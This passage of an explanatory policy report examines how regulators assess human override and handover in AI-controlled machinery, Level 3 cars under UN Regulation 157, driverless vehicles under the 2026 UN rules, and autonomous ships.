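The EU amended the regulation in July 2026 but did not grant this delay. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts machinery from the direct application of most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) confirms that the amendment took effect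 on 27 July and that the Machinery Regulation still applies from January 2027. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, notes that negotiators received the machinery change at short notice and argued over it for a long time.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, make the trade unions' case against the change. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes, so the emergency brake does not engage. The driver gets no explanation and has no record showing whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

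The regulation's one-year record partly addresses this complaint, but its only purpose is to let manufacturers show compliance when a national authority asks. The regulation gives the driver and the safety representative no right to see the data.

Ståhl and Romani also worry that the definition of "safety component" is shrinking. The Omnibus bases the definition on the purpose the provider gives the system, and excludes systems intended solely for functions such as user assistance or convenience. Emergency braking sold to prevent collisions should still count. But a company that sells much the same function as driver assistance could argue that it does not, even if drivers come to rely on it in the same way.

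### Whether AI belongs inside a safety function

Engineers in functional safety, the field that deals with protective control systems, have long been wary of AI. The field's general standard, IEC 61508, advises against using AI to correct faults at all but the lowest of its four safety levels. One reason is the failure rate. Suppose people approach a robot ten times an hour and a network misses one approach in 10,000. That is one dangerous miss every 1,000 hours, a thousand times the rate that level d permits. To reach level d, the network could miss no more than one approach in 10 million, and showing this would take 30 million independent approaches without a miss.

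Conventional sensors have their own weaknesses. A laser scanner may cover only a thin slice of the room and cannot distinguish a person from a pallet. At the Commission's April 2025 meeting, the research institute of the European trade unions noted that workers sometimes had to wear special clothing so that a protective device could detect them. Relying on distance is even more of a problem with humanoids, because a robot that stops whenever someone comes close cannot hand that person a box, an objection quoted in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*.

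ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in January 2024 (ISO/IEC, 2024), covers AI that performs a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools for designing safety functions. It also distinguishes AI technologies for which existing safety standards are enough, those for which additional methods could fill the gap, and those for which no known methods would be adequate. *ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024*, a summary by the testing company Nemko Digital, describes three protective measures: a non-AI backup, a supervisor that limits the AI's outputs, and several AI models that vote. Voting is the least convincing of these if the models were trained on similar images, because they may all miss the same person.

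A cautious design keeps the conventional scanner and its 2-metre stopping zone, and uses the network only to slow the robot earlier. If the network misses someone, the robot slows down later than it should but still stops in time. If the manufacturer instead shrinks the scanner's zone to save space, relying on the network to detect people sooner, the network is performing a safety function, however the manufacturer describes it.

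TR 5469 does not specify how well such a network must perform. According to Nemko Digital, it does not translate AI performance into the established safety levels, and a company cannot obtain certification against it alone. Controls, Drives & Automation's *Physical AI Full stack safety* reports that Agility and Nvidia will check Digit's software, AI components and cybersecurity against standards including TR 5469 before final third-party certification. Assessors can use TR 5469 as a list of questions, but they will have to decide for themselves what counts as a pass. Melchior, who has proposed a certification framework for AI-controlled machines, wants explicit criteria, including a reported figure for common-cause failures and tests of how the AI is monitored when conditions differ from its training data.

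A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to be firmer. Its scope, as BSI describes it, is largely the same, but its first part is titled "Requirements". Voting on a committee draft of the third part, which contains examples, closed in April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project record. NVIDIA, which sells computers and safety software for robots, says it leads work on this series and on IEC 61508. Boston Dynamics and Agility are among the leaders of the US group working on the humanoid standard. These companies have much of the practical knowledge, but they also have an interest in requirements that their own products can meet. Assessors may have to examine the first AI safety components under the Machinery Regulation before TS 22440 is available.

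## Handing control back to a driver: UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation No. 157 was the first binding international rule for cars that drive themselves and then return control to a person. According to the United Nations treaty record, it took effect on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate oncoming traffic. Unlike a robot's emergency stop, this handover needs a person who can drive, and that person may not have been watching the road for the past half hour if, for example, they were watching a film.

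The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h, which in practice restricted them to traffic jams. The amended text, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), allows up to 130 km/h. Above 60 km/h, the car must be able to change lanes by itself to reach a safer place to stop. These are Level 3 systems on the widely used scale from SAE International, an engineering association, which means the driver may look away from the road but must respond when the car signals them to take over.

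### From the first warning to a standstill

The system can start only if the driver is in the seat, belted and available to take over, and the car keeps checking all three. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt, the car issues a transition demand, a request to take control. To count as available, the driver must have met at least two criteria, such as blinking, moving the head or touching a control, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise the car gives a distinctive warning, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, the car issues a transition demand.

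If a driver falls asleep just after meeting these criteria, the car may take 30 seconds to detect it. The car then warns the driver for 15 seconds and waits at least 10 more before it begins to stop. At 130 km/h, it covers about 2 km in those 55 seconds. It is still driving itself, so the delay matters only if it needs the driver during that time.

The car must also issue a transition demand when it is about to leave its operational design domain. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, it must do so early enough to stop before the exit if the driver never responds. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it must do so as soon as it detects the event.

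| Time since the demand | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and switches off films and other entertainment on its built-in screens |
| By 4 seconds | Escalates the warning, which must now include vibration or another physical cue |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", with hazard lights and braking that should not exceed 4 m/s² |
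| About 14 seconds from 60 km/h, or 19 from 130 km/h | Reaches a standstill, if it starts braking at 10 seconds and brakes at that limit |

After a severe failure, the car may start the manoeuvre immediately. Once it has stopped, it must not move off without manual input, and the driver cannot use the system again until the next engine start.

At 130 km/h, the car travels about 520 metres during the full sequence, 360 while it waits for the driver to respond and 160 while it brakes. The regulation requires the sensors to detect objects only 150 metres ahead at that speed, which the car covers in about four seconds. A driver who is reading therefore cannot be relied on to avoid a stationary lorry that has just come into view. The regulation requires the car itself to brake for the lorry, and to keep driving while it waits for the driver to respond.

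### How a driver overrides the car

Drivers can also take over without waiting for a demand. Turning the wheel overrides the car's steering if the driver applies enough force for long enough. The manufacturer chooses these thresholds and must vary them according to signs of attention, presumably so that a driver watching the road can take over with less effort, while one reaching for a bag is less likely to do so by accident. Braking harder than the car is already braking overrides its speed control. Pressing the accelerator may also override it, but only if the system still meets the regulation's requirements.

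A driver can override the system without switching it off. If the driver brakes without holding the wheel, the car slows down, continues to steer and issues a transition demand. The system switches off if the driver brakes or accelerates while holding the wheel, or steers past the threshold. During a transition demand, taking hold of the wheel is enough, provided the car confirms that the driver is attentive. These conditions prevent the car from being left with nobody steering if the driver presses a pedal by accident.

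The off switch needs similar protection, such as a long press, a double press or two simultaneous inputs. The car must also ensure that the driver has control of the steering when the system switches off. It must not then switch to an assistance mode that continuously steers or controls speed, which a driver could easily mistake for self-driving. Automatic emergency braking remains available.

According to the regulation's introduction, the driver can override the system "at any time", but the detailed rules contain exceptions. The system may weaken or suppress a driver's input if it calculates that the input would cause an imminent collision. During an emergency manoeuvre, it may delay switching off until the danger has passed. After a severe failure, it may use other strategies for switching off, which the manufacturer must declare in advance.

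Suppressing the driver's input makes sense when a startled driver swerves towards a lorry. But the car relies on its own sensors to decide when to do this, and if they wrongly detect a lorry in the next lane, the car could resist a driver who is steering away from a real obstacle. That would be a common-cause failure, and the design resembles Boeing's decision to stop the control column from interrupting MCAS. The regulation does require that a single misperception not cause a hazard. The car's data recorder must also log every suppressed input, so investigators can look for such cases after a crash.

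### What the technical service checks

A technical service, the testing organisation that works for the approval authority, examines the system in three stages. It first audits the manufacturer's documents, including the evidence for the steering thresholds and for the signs that a driver is available. The approval authority also simulates a fault in at least one unit, but the regulation rules out testing several faults at once. If one event could disable both the driver camera and a steering sensor, an assessor would have to find this in the manufacturer's analysis.

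The technical service then tests the handover in both directions on a test track. The system must not start while the belt is unfastened, and it must issue a transition demand when the driver leaves the seat, escalate its warnings and carry out the stopping manoeuvre. Testers also try each override and check that the off switch is protected against accidental use. They can induce faults or bring the car to the limits of its operating conditions. If the car passes, it moves on to public-road tests, which must include driver interventions by steering wheel, accelerator and brake.

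The pass criteria come from the technical requirements, none of which specifies how quickly a sample of ordinary drivers must take over. The tests therefore do not show whether ten seconds is long enough.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) provides the largest body of evidence, combining 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each experimental condition. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 and a range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Because each one averages over several drivers, individual drivers' times vary more widely than these figures show.

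Drivers took 1.33 seconds longer to take over when holding a device such as a phone. This exposes a gap in the regulation, since the car can switch off its own screens but not the driver's phone. Drivers were also about a second faster the second time they had to take over, which suggests that experiments with repeated trials underestimate how long drivers would take to respond to a first, unexpected demand.

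Drivers also take longer to resume control when they are given more time. The slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so it does not show that people need 20 seconds in an emergency. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) studied similarly unhurried handovers. Claims Journal (2017) reported that the study's 26 participants, aged 20 to 52, took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds in a simulator at 70 mph. Drivers occupied with another task were slower, and their times varied more.

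Results from real cars are more reassuring. In *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic*, by Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues, every participant switched off the automation within ten seconds. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They cite 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers, with averages ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. But they warn that takeover times typically have a long tail of slow responses, so no fixed allowance can suit every driver.

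A rough calculation shows how much the tail matters. It assumes that individual times follow a log-normal distribution, which has such a tail, with a standard deviation of half the mean. With a mean of 2.72 seconds, about one driver in 700 would need more than ten seconds. With a mean of 3.61 seconds, the average Zhang and colleagues found for people holding a device, about one in 120 would. If 10,000 cars each issued one demand a day, between 14 and 83 responses would be late each day. Drivers who are asleep or ill would add to these numbers, and the experiments provide little evidence about them. Zhang and colleagues note that averages leave out people who never respond, and that their results cannot establish a safe time allowance.

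Defenders of the regulation can reply that if the driver responds late, the car will stop rather than crash. If the car had followed the quickest sequence from 130 km/h, it would have been stationary for almost seven seconds by the time the slowest person in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment took over. The reply is strong in a traffic jam, where the surrounding cars are also slow or stationary. On a fast motorway, its strength depends on where the car stops. The regulation requires the car to stop where the risk is lowest in the circumstances, but that may be its own lane if traffic blocks the way to the hard shoulder.

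Liang and colleagues favour an adaptive allowance, equal to the time the car predicts the driver will need plus a buffer. They found that lengthening the allowance improves outcomes up to a point and then worsens them, partly because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. The regulation already permits some adaptation, because the car may start the stopping manoeuvre ten seconds after the request or later. However, a car could predict a quick response from someone who is about to fall asleep.

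Approved cars could supply better evidence because their recorders must log each transition demand, the driver's response and any stopping manoeuvre, with times accurate to within a second. Regulators could use these logs to work out the distribution of takeover times among ordinary owners, though national law determines who may see the data.

### Hands on the wheel and awareness of the road

If the driver responds too late, the car can protect them by stopping. This ability does not protect a driver who takes the wheel too early, because the driver is in charge once the system is off, even if they have not noticed, for example, a motorcycle alongside.

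Some researchers measure how long drivers take to put their hands back on the wheel. Liang and colleagues instead measure the time to the first deliberate input, usually a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10%. They report that the time people need to get physically ready varies little between situations, perhaps because it is close to a reflex. A test that measured only the time until the driver's hands were on the wheel could therefore make a difficult handover look as easy as a simple one.

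Even a deliberate input may come before the driver understands the situation. In 72% of the requests that Pipkorn and colleagues studied, drivers looked at the instrument display before putting their hands on the wheel. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that faster takeovers were associated with harsher acceleration, less stable lane keeping and a moderate increase in crashes. An urgent situation can produce both a quick response and a crash, so haste may not be the cause. Still, the association is a good reason not to treat a short takeover time as a success in itself.

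The regulation partly addresses this by requiring a driver who takes the wheel after a transition demand to also appear attentive, which the car can judge from a gaze at the road or mirrors, or from head movements directed towards driving. These signs don't show what the driver has understood. In *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this more closely by combining pupil size and eye movements into an awareness score. They analysed valid trials from only 27 of their 42 participants, whereas a car would need a usable measurement from every driver, including those wearing sunglasses.

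Approval authorities could test awareness indirectly. A technical service could recruit ordinary drivers, have another vehicle merge or brake a few seconds after the handover, and record whether the drivers respond appropriately. This would cost more than checking the wheel with a test engineer, but it would measure whether drivers can do what the regulation relies on them to do.

### Driver assistance under Regulation 171

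Most cars that steer themselves on motorways use driver-assistance systems, which SAE places at Level 2. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers these systems. The driver must supervise throughout and always remains responsible. The system monitors the driver's hands, eyes or both, gives warnings when attention lapses, and stops the car if the driver does not respond. The regulation defines override broadly, as any temporary intervention through the brakes, transmission, accelerator or steering.

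A driver using a Level 2 system is not guaranteed ten seconds to take over. The system may not detect that it has reached its limits, so the driver has to notice the problem without a prompt. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) found that many Level 2 interventions had no takeover request, and measured the driver's actions relative to the moment the system disengaged. Without a request, the usual takeover time cannot be measured, and safety depends on whether the driver was already paying attention.

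According to the regulation, better systems may lead drivers to supervise less, a form of the automation bias that the EU AI Act also addresses. The regulation also states that driver monitoring can detect physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly assess whether a driver's mind is wandering. Tests with alert volunteers tend to hide this problem. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested Level 2 cars with young, experienced and highly attentive drivers, and notes that its takeover times are rather short as a result.

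### Why manufacturers withdrew their Level 3 cars

Approval under Regulation 157 covers the car, while national traffic law determines what its driver may do. Britain, for example, has a separate listing of self-driving vehicles, as the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* explains. A country can therefore admit a car through mutual recognition without allowing its driver to watch a film while the system is driving.

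Few people have used such a car. According to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*, Mercedes-Benz introduced its Drive Pilot system in 2022, and BMW followed in March 2024 with Personal Pilot, a €6,000 function that worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h. BMW decided to drop it from the revised 7 Series in April 2026, citing limited customer benefit and a lack of demand. S&P Global (2026) reported that Mercedes was expected to remove Drive Pilot from its revised S-Class and EQS that year, even though it had raised the system's top speed in Germany to 95 km/h. Stellantis had shelved its system in 2025.

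Mercedes had also sold Drive Pilot in the United States. In January 2026, Dnistran reported in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that Drive Pilot's withdrawal left American buyers without an eyes-off system. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* attributed the decision to rising costs, limited usability and changes among suppliers.

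These reasons are commercial and are not evidence that handovers failed. But the withdrawals will limit what regulators can learn from ordinary owners just as manufacturers prepare for higher speeds. WardsAuto reported that Mercedes is developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (about 130 km/h), the regulation's upper limit.

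## Driverless vehicles: the UN rules of June 2026

Regulation 157 was written for cars that can hand control back to somebody, but a robotaxi may carry only a passenger in the back seat, or nobody. On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted rules for vehicles that do all the driving within their operational design domain, whether or not they rely on a driver as a backup. The rules take two forms, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which have much the same technical requirements and cover cars, buses and lorries. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the forum also amended about 90 older regulations so that they apply to vehicles with automated driving, including those without ordinary driver controls.

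### Two routes into national law

Regulation 185 falls under the 1958 Agreement, so countries that apply it must accept each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation falls under a separate 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States, China and Canada. It creates no approvals, and each country decides how to write the requirements into its own law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), members should start that process after the vote and must explain in writing if they find they cannot adopt the text.

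Neither text binds manufacturers by itself yet. Twelve members of the 1998 Agreement, including the United States, China, the EU, Japan and Russia, voted for the Global Technical Regulation, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to *ADS* (2026), a page on the vehicle regulation tracking site GlobalAutoRegs. UN News reported that Regulation 185 was about a month from entering into force, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object. The regulation will take effect around 30 January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the parties object.

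A guidance document will explain how to apply both texts but will not add obligations. The forum expects to vote on it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). Manufacturers could therefore apply for approval before regulators have formally agreed on how to interpret the rules.

### What a manufacturer has to show

Regulation 157 can set specific requirements, such as that a warning must escalate within four seconds. A vehicle that drives itself through a city meets too many situations for a list of such requirements to cover, so the 2026 rules rely mostly on the manufacturer's argument that the vehicle is safe and on outside reviewers who examine that argument.

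The manufacturer needs a safety management system, which is its set of processes for finding hazards, controlling suppliers and handling changes over the life of the vehicle. An auditor checks that these processes work. The manufacturer must also write a safety case, which supports claims about the vehicle's safety with evidence. For example, it might claim that the vehicle gives way to pedestrians at crossings without traffic lights, and support this with tests there in all the light and weather the domain includes. In April 2026 the European Commission drafted guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, on whether a set of tests covers enough. The guidance uses the operating environment, the behaviours the vehicle needs, the types of scenario and the traffic rules together, because none of them is a reliable measure alone.

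Someone independent must review the safety case. In its comments on the January draft, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, noted that the draft did not specify whether the reviewer had to be from outside the company. The Alliance would prefer the rules to allow internal reviewers with enough organisational separation. This is common practice in the industry, but the Boeing employees who checked the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf were also formally separate.

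Most of the test evidence will probably come from simulation, because a computer can run a dangerous scenario thousands of times with small variations. The manufacturer therefore has to show that its simulator is credible. Earlier UN guidelines on validating automated driving divide credibility into five properties: what the simulator can represent, how accurately it does so, whether its software is correct, whether its users are competent, and whether the simulator suits its purpose.

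Manufacturers can check a simulator's accuracy against track tests. Suppose a real car stops an average of 3.0 metres short of a dummy over 20 runs, and the simulated car stops 3.4 metres short. The 0.4-metre error hardly matters in this test, but in another scenario the simulated car might miss a pedestrian by 0.3 metres where the real car would have hit them. The manufacturer should correct the model, or count every simulated gap of less than 0.4 metres as a collision and add an allowance for variation between runs. Simulated cameras are harder to check, because an image can look realistic to a person but lack the glare that causes errors in a neural network.

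The Alliance considered the draft's simulation requirements far too detailed because they covered even the qualifications of individual staff. The complaint about paperwork seems fair, but an authority that accepts a million simulated miles as evidence has to know who built the simulated pedestrians and how. An ISO standard on simulation, published in November 2026, could give authorities a shared reference, although ISO standards are not binding until a law or contract refers to them.

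Track and road tests provide measurements for checking the simulator, and road tests also expose the vehicle to unscripted events. If the vehicle collides with something during these tests, the draft guidance calls for an analysis of the cause. If the driving system contributed to the collision, the manufacturer must show before approval that it has dealt with the problem.

The authority can then run its own confirmatory tests. Assessors choose scenarios by studying the safety case, and may test inside the operational design domain, at its edge or beyond it. Tests beyond the domain are the most relevant to override because they show, for example, whether a vehicle approved for clear weather stops sensibly when it drives into fog. Under the Global Technical Regulation, each country decides whether to run confirmatory tests. The guidance suggests the laboratory standard ISO/IEC 17025 as a reference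 for test facilities but does not require accreditation.

Under the April guidance, tests that involve people should use participants who resemble the expected users, not just engineers, and manufacturers are encouraged to justify how many they recruit. But the drafters removed references to user numbers and statistical methods from the guidance on testing the fallback response. The long tail of takeover times under Regulation 157 suggests that small samples are particularly misleading in those tests.

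After approval, a data recorder must store safety-relevant events. An amendment proposed in May 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require it to keep images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after. Manufacturers must also monitor their fleets and report serious occurrences. The Alliance objected that the draft's injury threshold, "medical attention", could cover someone who went to a pharmacy for a bandage.

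### What a competent and careful driver would do

Under the general standard, the vehicle must be free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". This is more demanding than matching the average driver's safety, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A manufacturer that compares its vehicle with ordinary crash statistics therefore has to adjust them, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* notes that such data need to be selected and interpreted appropriately.

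The guidance describes two kinds of method. A reference-driver method compares the vehicle with a model of a human driver in the same situation. Regulation 157 includes such a model for when another car cuts in, in which the driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, then brakes at about 7.6 metres per second squared. A behaviour-based method starts from what a careful driver does, such as slowing down beside parked cars in case a child runs out.

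The two can give opposite results. The table uses the same braking rate throughout and assumes the automated car reacts in half a second.

| Driver | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|
| Reference driver at 50 km/h | 29 metres |
| Automated car at 50 km/h | 20 metres |
| Reference driver who has slowed to 30 km/h | 14 metres |

If a child steps out 17 metres ahead, the automated car hits the child at about 23 km/h. The reference driver, travelling at the same speed, would hit the child at about 48 km/h, but a driver who had slowed down for the parked cars would stop in time. A manufacturer could pass a comparison with the reference driver by giving the car quick reactions alone. To pass a comparison with the driver who slowed down, it would have to change how the car drives.

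The guidance treats neither approach as better and allows combinations. Manufacturers should explain their choice and account for national differences, since a careful driver in one country may yield where a careful driver in another would proceed. The guidance leaves the method open partly because there are no agreed measurements. The Alliance quotes a proposed rule of January 2025 in which NHTSA admitted that the data, methods and metrics for such standards "do not yet exist".

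This is a good reason not to impose a single formula, but authorities could still require every manufacturer to report results from both families of methods. If a vehicle did well on one and badly on the other, the authorities would know to ask why.

### How far a fleet would have to drive

Crash records offer a more direct comparison, but deaths are rare even among human drivers. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, calculated how far automated vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. They used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Under the zero-failure rule, showing with 95% confidence that a fleet does better takes

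3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. To estimate the rate itself to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles.

Such distances now seem within reach. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, published crash data for 127 million miles without a human driver up to September 2025, and its total has probably passed 275 million since. If there had been no fatal crashes in those 127 million miles, a regulator could conclude that the rate was below about 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly twice the human figure. But Waymo's cars had already been involved in at least two fatal crashes. In both, another vehicle ran into the Waymo car. If a regulator counts both crashes, the upper limit rises to about 5 per 100 million. If it excludes them because the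 Waymo car was not to blame, it should exclude comparable crashes from the human figures too.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are more common. Waymo's analysis of the same 127 million miles found about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than its benchmark for human drivers in the same cities. This is good evidence that the service has been safer than ordinary driving there, but it does not show whether the cars are as safe as a careful driver or how they would perform on snowy roads in another country. Waymo also changed its software repeatedly over those miles, so the results cover a series of systems, not just the latest one.

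Regulators are looking for safety measures that provide data faster than crash counts do. In October 2026, the European Commission presented a study, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, that used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a large study of human driving. Its researchers tested how well simple measures separated crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, and time to a collision scored 0.832. Such measures could help a manufacturer detect a bad update within days. They would have to be checked again on automated vehicles, which may follow closely without the slow reactions that make close following dangerous for human drivers.

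### Overriding a vehicle with no driver

Under Regulation 157, a driver can usually take over by turning the wheel firmly enough. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that disabling the manual controls while the system drives can count as a safeguard against misuse under the new rules. This makes sense in a robotaxi, where a child or a drunk passenger might otherwise grab the wheel.

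In October 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed to make the limit explicit. The adopted text could be misread as requiring the system to start handing over control whenever a user asks. In a vehicle that needs no backup driver, the proposal would allow a handover only if the system judges that the person is available to drive.

Passengers can still request a stop, and the EU's own 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, require a means of doing so. But the vehicle selects where to stop, so a passenger on a long bridge might wait several minutes. A robot's emergency stop, by contrast, takes priority over all its other functions. An assessor could measure the time from request to standstill in different places and check that the passenger can then open the door.

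People outside the vehicle may also have some control. In October 2026, a British paper proposed grouping the many terms for remote support into four categories.

| Category | What the remote person does | Who drives |
|---|---|---|
| Remote termination | Disables automated driving until someone lifts the order | Nobody, once the vehicle has stopped |
| Fleet management | Watches the vehicles | The automated system |
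| Remote assistance | Provides information, such as which lane is open | The automated system |
| Remote driving | Steers and brakes | The remote person |

Robotaxis usually use remote assistance. It tolerates delay better than remote driving because the vehicle remains responsible for avoiding collisions while it waits. Yet the UN working group listed remote assistance among the subjects the original rules do not address. The British paper suggests possible new requirements for how a vehicle behaves when expected help does not arrive.

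On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo later said that its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation from a person, and that the outage had caused a spike in these requests. Its cars had passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but some waited too long for a response.

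A rough calculation shows how quickly such a service can become overloaded. If each of 1,000 cars requests help once an hour and each answer takes 20 seconds, about six people are busy at any time. If each car reaches a dark signal every five minutes and requests help every time, about 67 people are busy. The outage is a common-cause failure of the remote backup, since one event makes many vehicles need the same few people at once. An assessor testing one car with one attentive helper would not discover this. The European Commission has since proposed requiring an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

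Police officers and firefighters also need a kind of override, often without a connection to the operator. Under guidance drafted by Britain in April, vehicles should be able to detect and respond to instructions to pull over, give way or avoid a road, whether these come from lights, sirens, signs or spoken messages. A manufacturer may instead rely on remote intervention or let the officer drive the vehicle, though the last option would not work for a robotaxi without a steering wheel.

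When no person intervenes, the vehicle has to reach a safe state by itself, and its attempt to do so can cause harm. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, struck her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over to clear the lane, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) while she was trapped underneath. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and the company recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a crash.

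The manoeuvre that injured the woman was a safety function, because pulling over is usually better than blocking a lane. A remote helper would have had only seconds to understand the situation and stop the car. The January draft of the UN rules required a vehicle to remain stationary after a collision unless a "road safety agent", such as a police officer, directed it to move. Under this rule, Cruise's car would have stayed where it was even though it had misidentified the type of crash.

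The Alliance objected that help may take a long time to arrive in some parts of the United States. This delay is a real risk, because a stationary car on a fast road can cause another crash. But a vehicle that cannot detect whether somebody is underneath it should not move merely to improve traffic flow. One compromise would be to let a remote person authorise the movement after checking cameras that cover the underside, provided the manufacturer can show that the check works in the dark.

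Regulators have postponed other questions about the automatic stop. Canada wants the safety case to list possible stopping places, such as the lane, the shoulder or a parking space, and the vehicle to choose among them. In July the group writing the guidance also postponed the question of what happens if a vehicle's stopping place contributes to a later collision.

### Missing pass marks and mutual recognition

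The most common criticism of the rules is that they contain few fixed pass marks. The Alliance argued that "competent and careful" has no measurable baseline and that nobody had specified how many scenarios are enough. US law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective so that manufacturers can certify their own compliance. The Alliance also considered the requirement that a vehicle's driving "shall not cause collisions" unachievable, and preferred a standard of no unreasonable risk.

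Japan's representative, who co-chairs the working group, described the lack of strict pass and fail criteria as deliberate, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The rules instead rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service. International associations of carmakers and suppliers welcomed this as leaving room for innovation. Avoiding strict criteria may also be safer, because a developer could tune a neural network to pass a published list of tests without making it drive much better on other roads.

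That argument applies to driving as a whole, but less to override. Regulators could set a maximum time for a remote helper to answer, or require a vehicle to stay still in a set of staged collisions, without dictating how its network works. Britain has also found a more basic problem in the text of Regulation 185, which has some requirements without instructions for assessing them and some assessment instructions that match no requirement.

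Assessment will be even harder for systems in which one AI model does everything from reading camera images to choosing the steering angle. Japan pointed out in October that developers may be unable to reproduce such a system's behaviour or find the root cause of an accident. It proposed that the working group first identify the issues and then consider specific requirements. The Netherlands suggested auditing how companies manage their AI, partly to avoid re-approving every model update. Each new AI model would still need to be tested to check whether the vehicle stops when a passenger asks.

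Manufacturers also worry about how much they must reveal. A safety case describes years of engineering work. The Alliance fears that an assessor might apply what it learned from one company's documents to a competitor, and that American courts could order companies to hand over their internal safety analyses. State vehicle administrators want more disclosure. Their association, AAMVA (2026), asked for independent review of safety cases, public summaries with trade secrets removed, and an international database of incidents. A summary could state how a vehicle responds to a passenger's stop request without revealing how its software recognises pedestrians.

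Under mutual recognition, these choices also affect other countries. In January, Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements for approval authorities also apply to those that receive another country's approval. Britain's representative answered that they apply only to the authority that grants it. Small countries therefore do not need to build a team of specialists, but the receiving authority may be unable to notice a weak safety case. Britain and its Vehicle Certification Agency have also raised the possibility of approving a driving system as a separate unit that several carmakers could install. This would avoid repeated assessments, but a system that brakes well in a small car may not do so in a van, and it could be unclear which company is responsible.

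The United States voted for the Global Technical Regulation, and the Alliance supported the vote despite its objections. The Alliance regards review before sale as a form of type approval that NHTSA has no legal authority to impose, and would rather the agency examine documents and monitor vehicles in use. AAMVA wants safety cases approved in advance and favours recognising results from other countries. For now, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on remote assistance, emergency responders and safety cases, and is accepting comments until 31 July 2027.

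China's representative told the UN working party in January that the country's national regulation builds on the draft Global Technical Regulation but adds more detailed provisions to suit its own regulatory system. A manufacturer could therefore reuse much of its evidence in China but still have more to prove. In its second phase, the UN working group has until January 2029 to propose amendments. It will meet first in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026.

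## Autonomous ships: the IMO code of May 2026

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, specifies in its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* that every autonomous ship should have a human master, or captain, who is responsible for it at all times. The UN's new vehicle rules, which came a month later, allow a robotaxi to operate without a human driver. A ship's master may work ashore in a remote operations centre and depend on a communications link to see and steer the ship, so an assessor has to examine the centre, the link and the master's working conditions as well as the ship.

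### Scope and legal status

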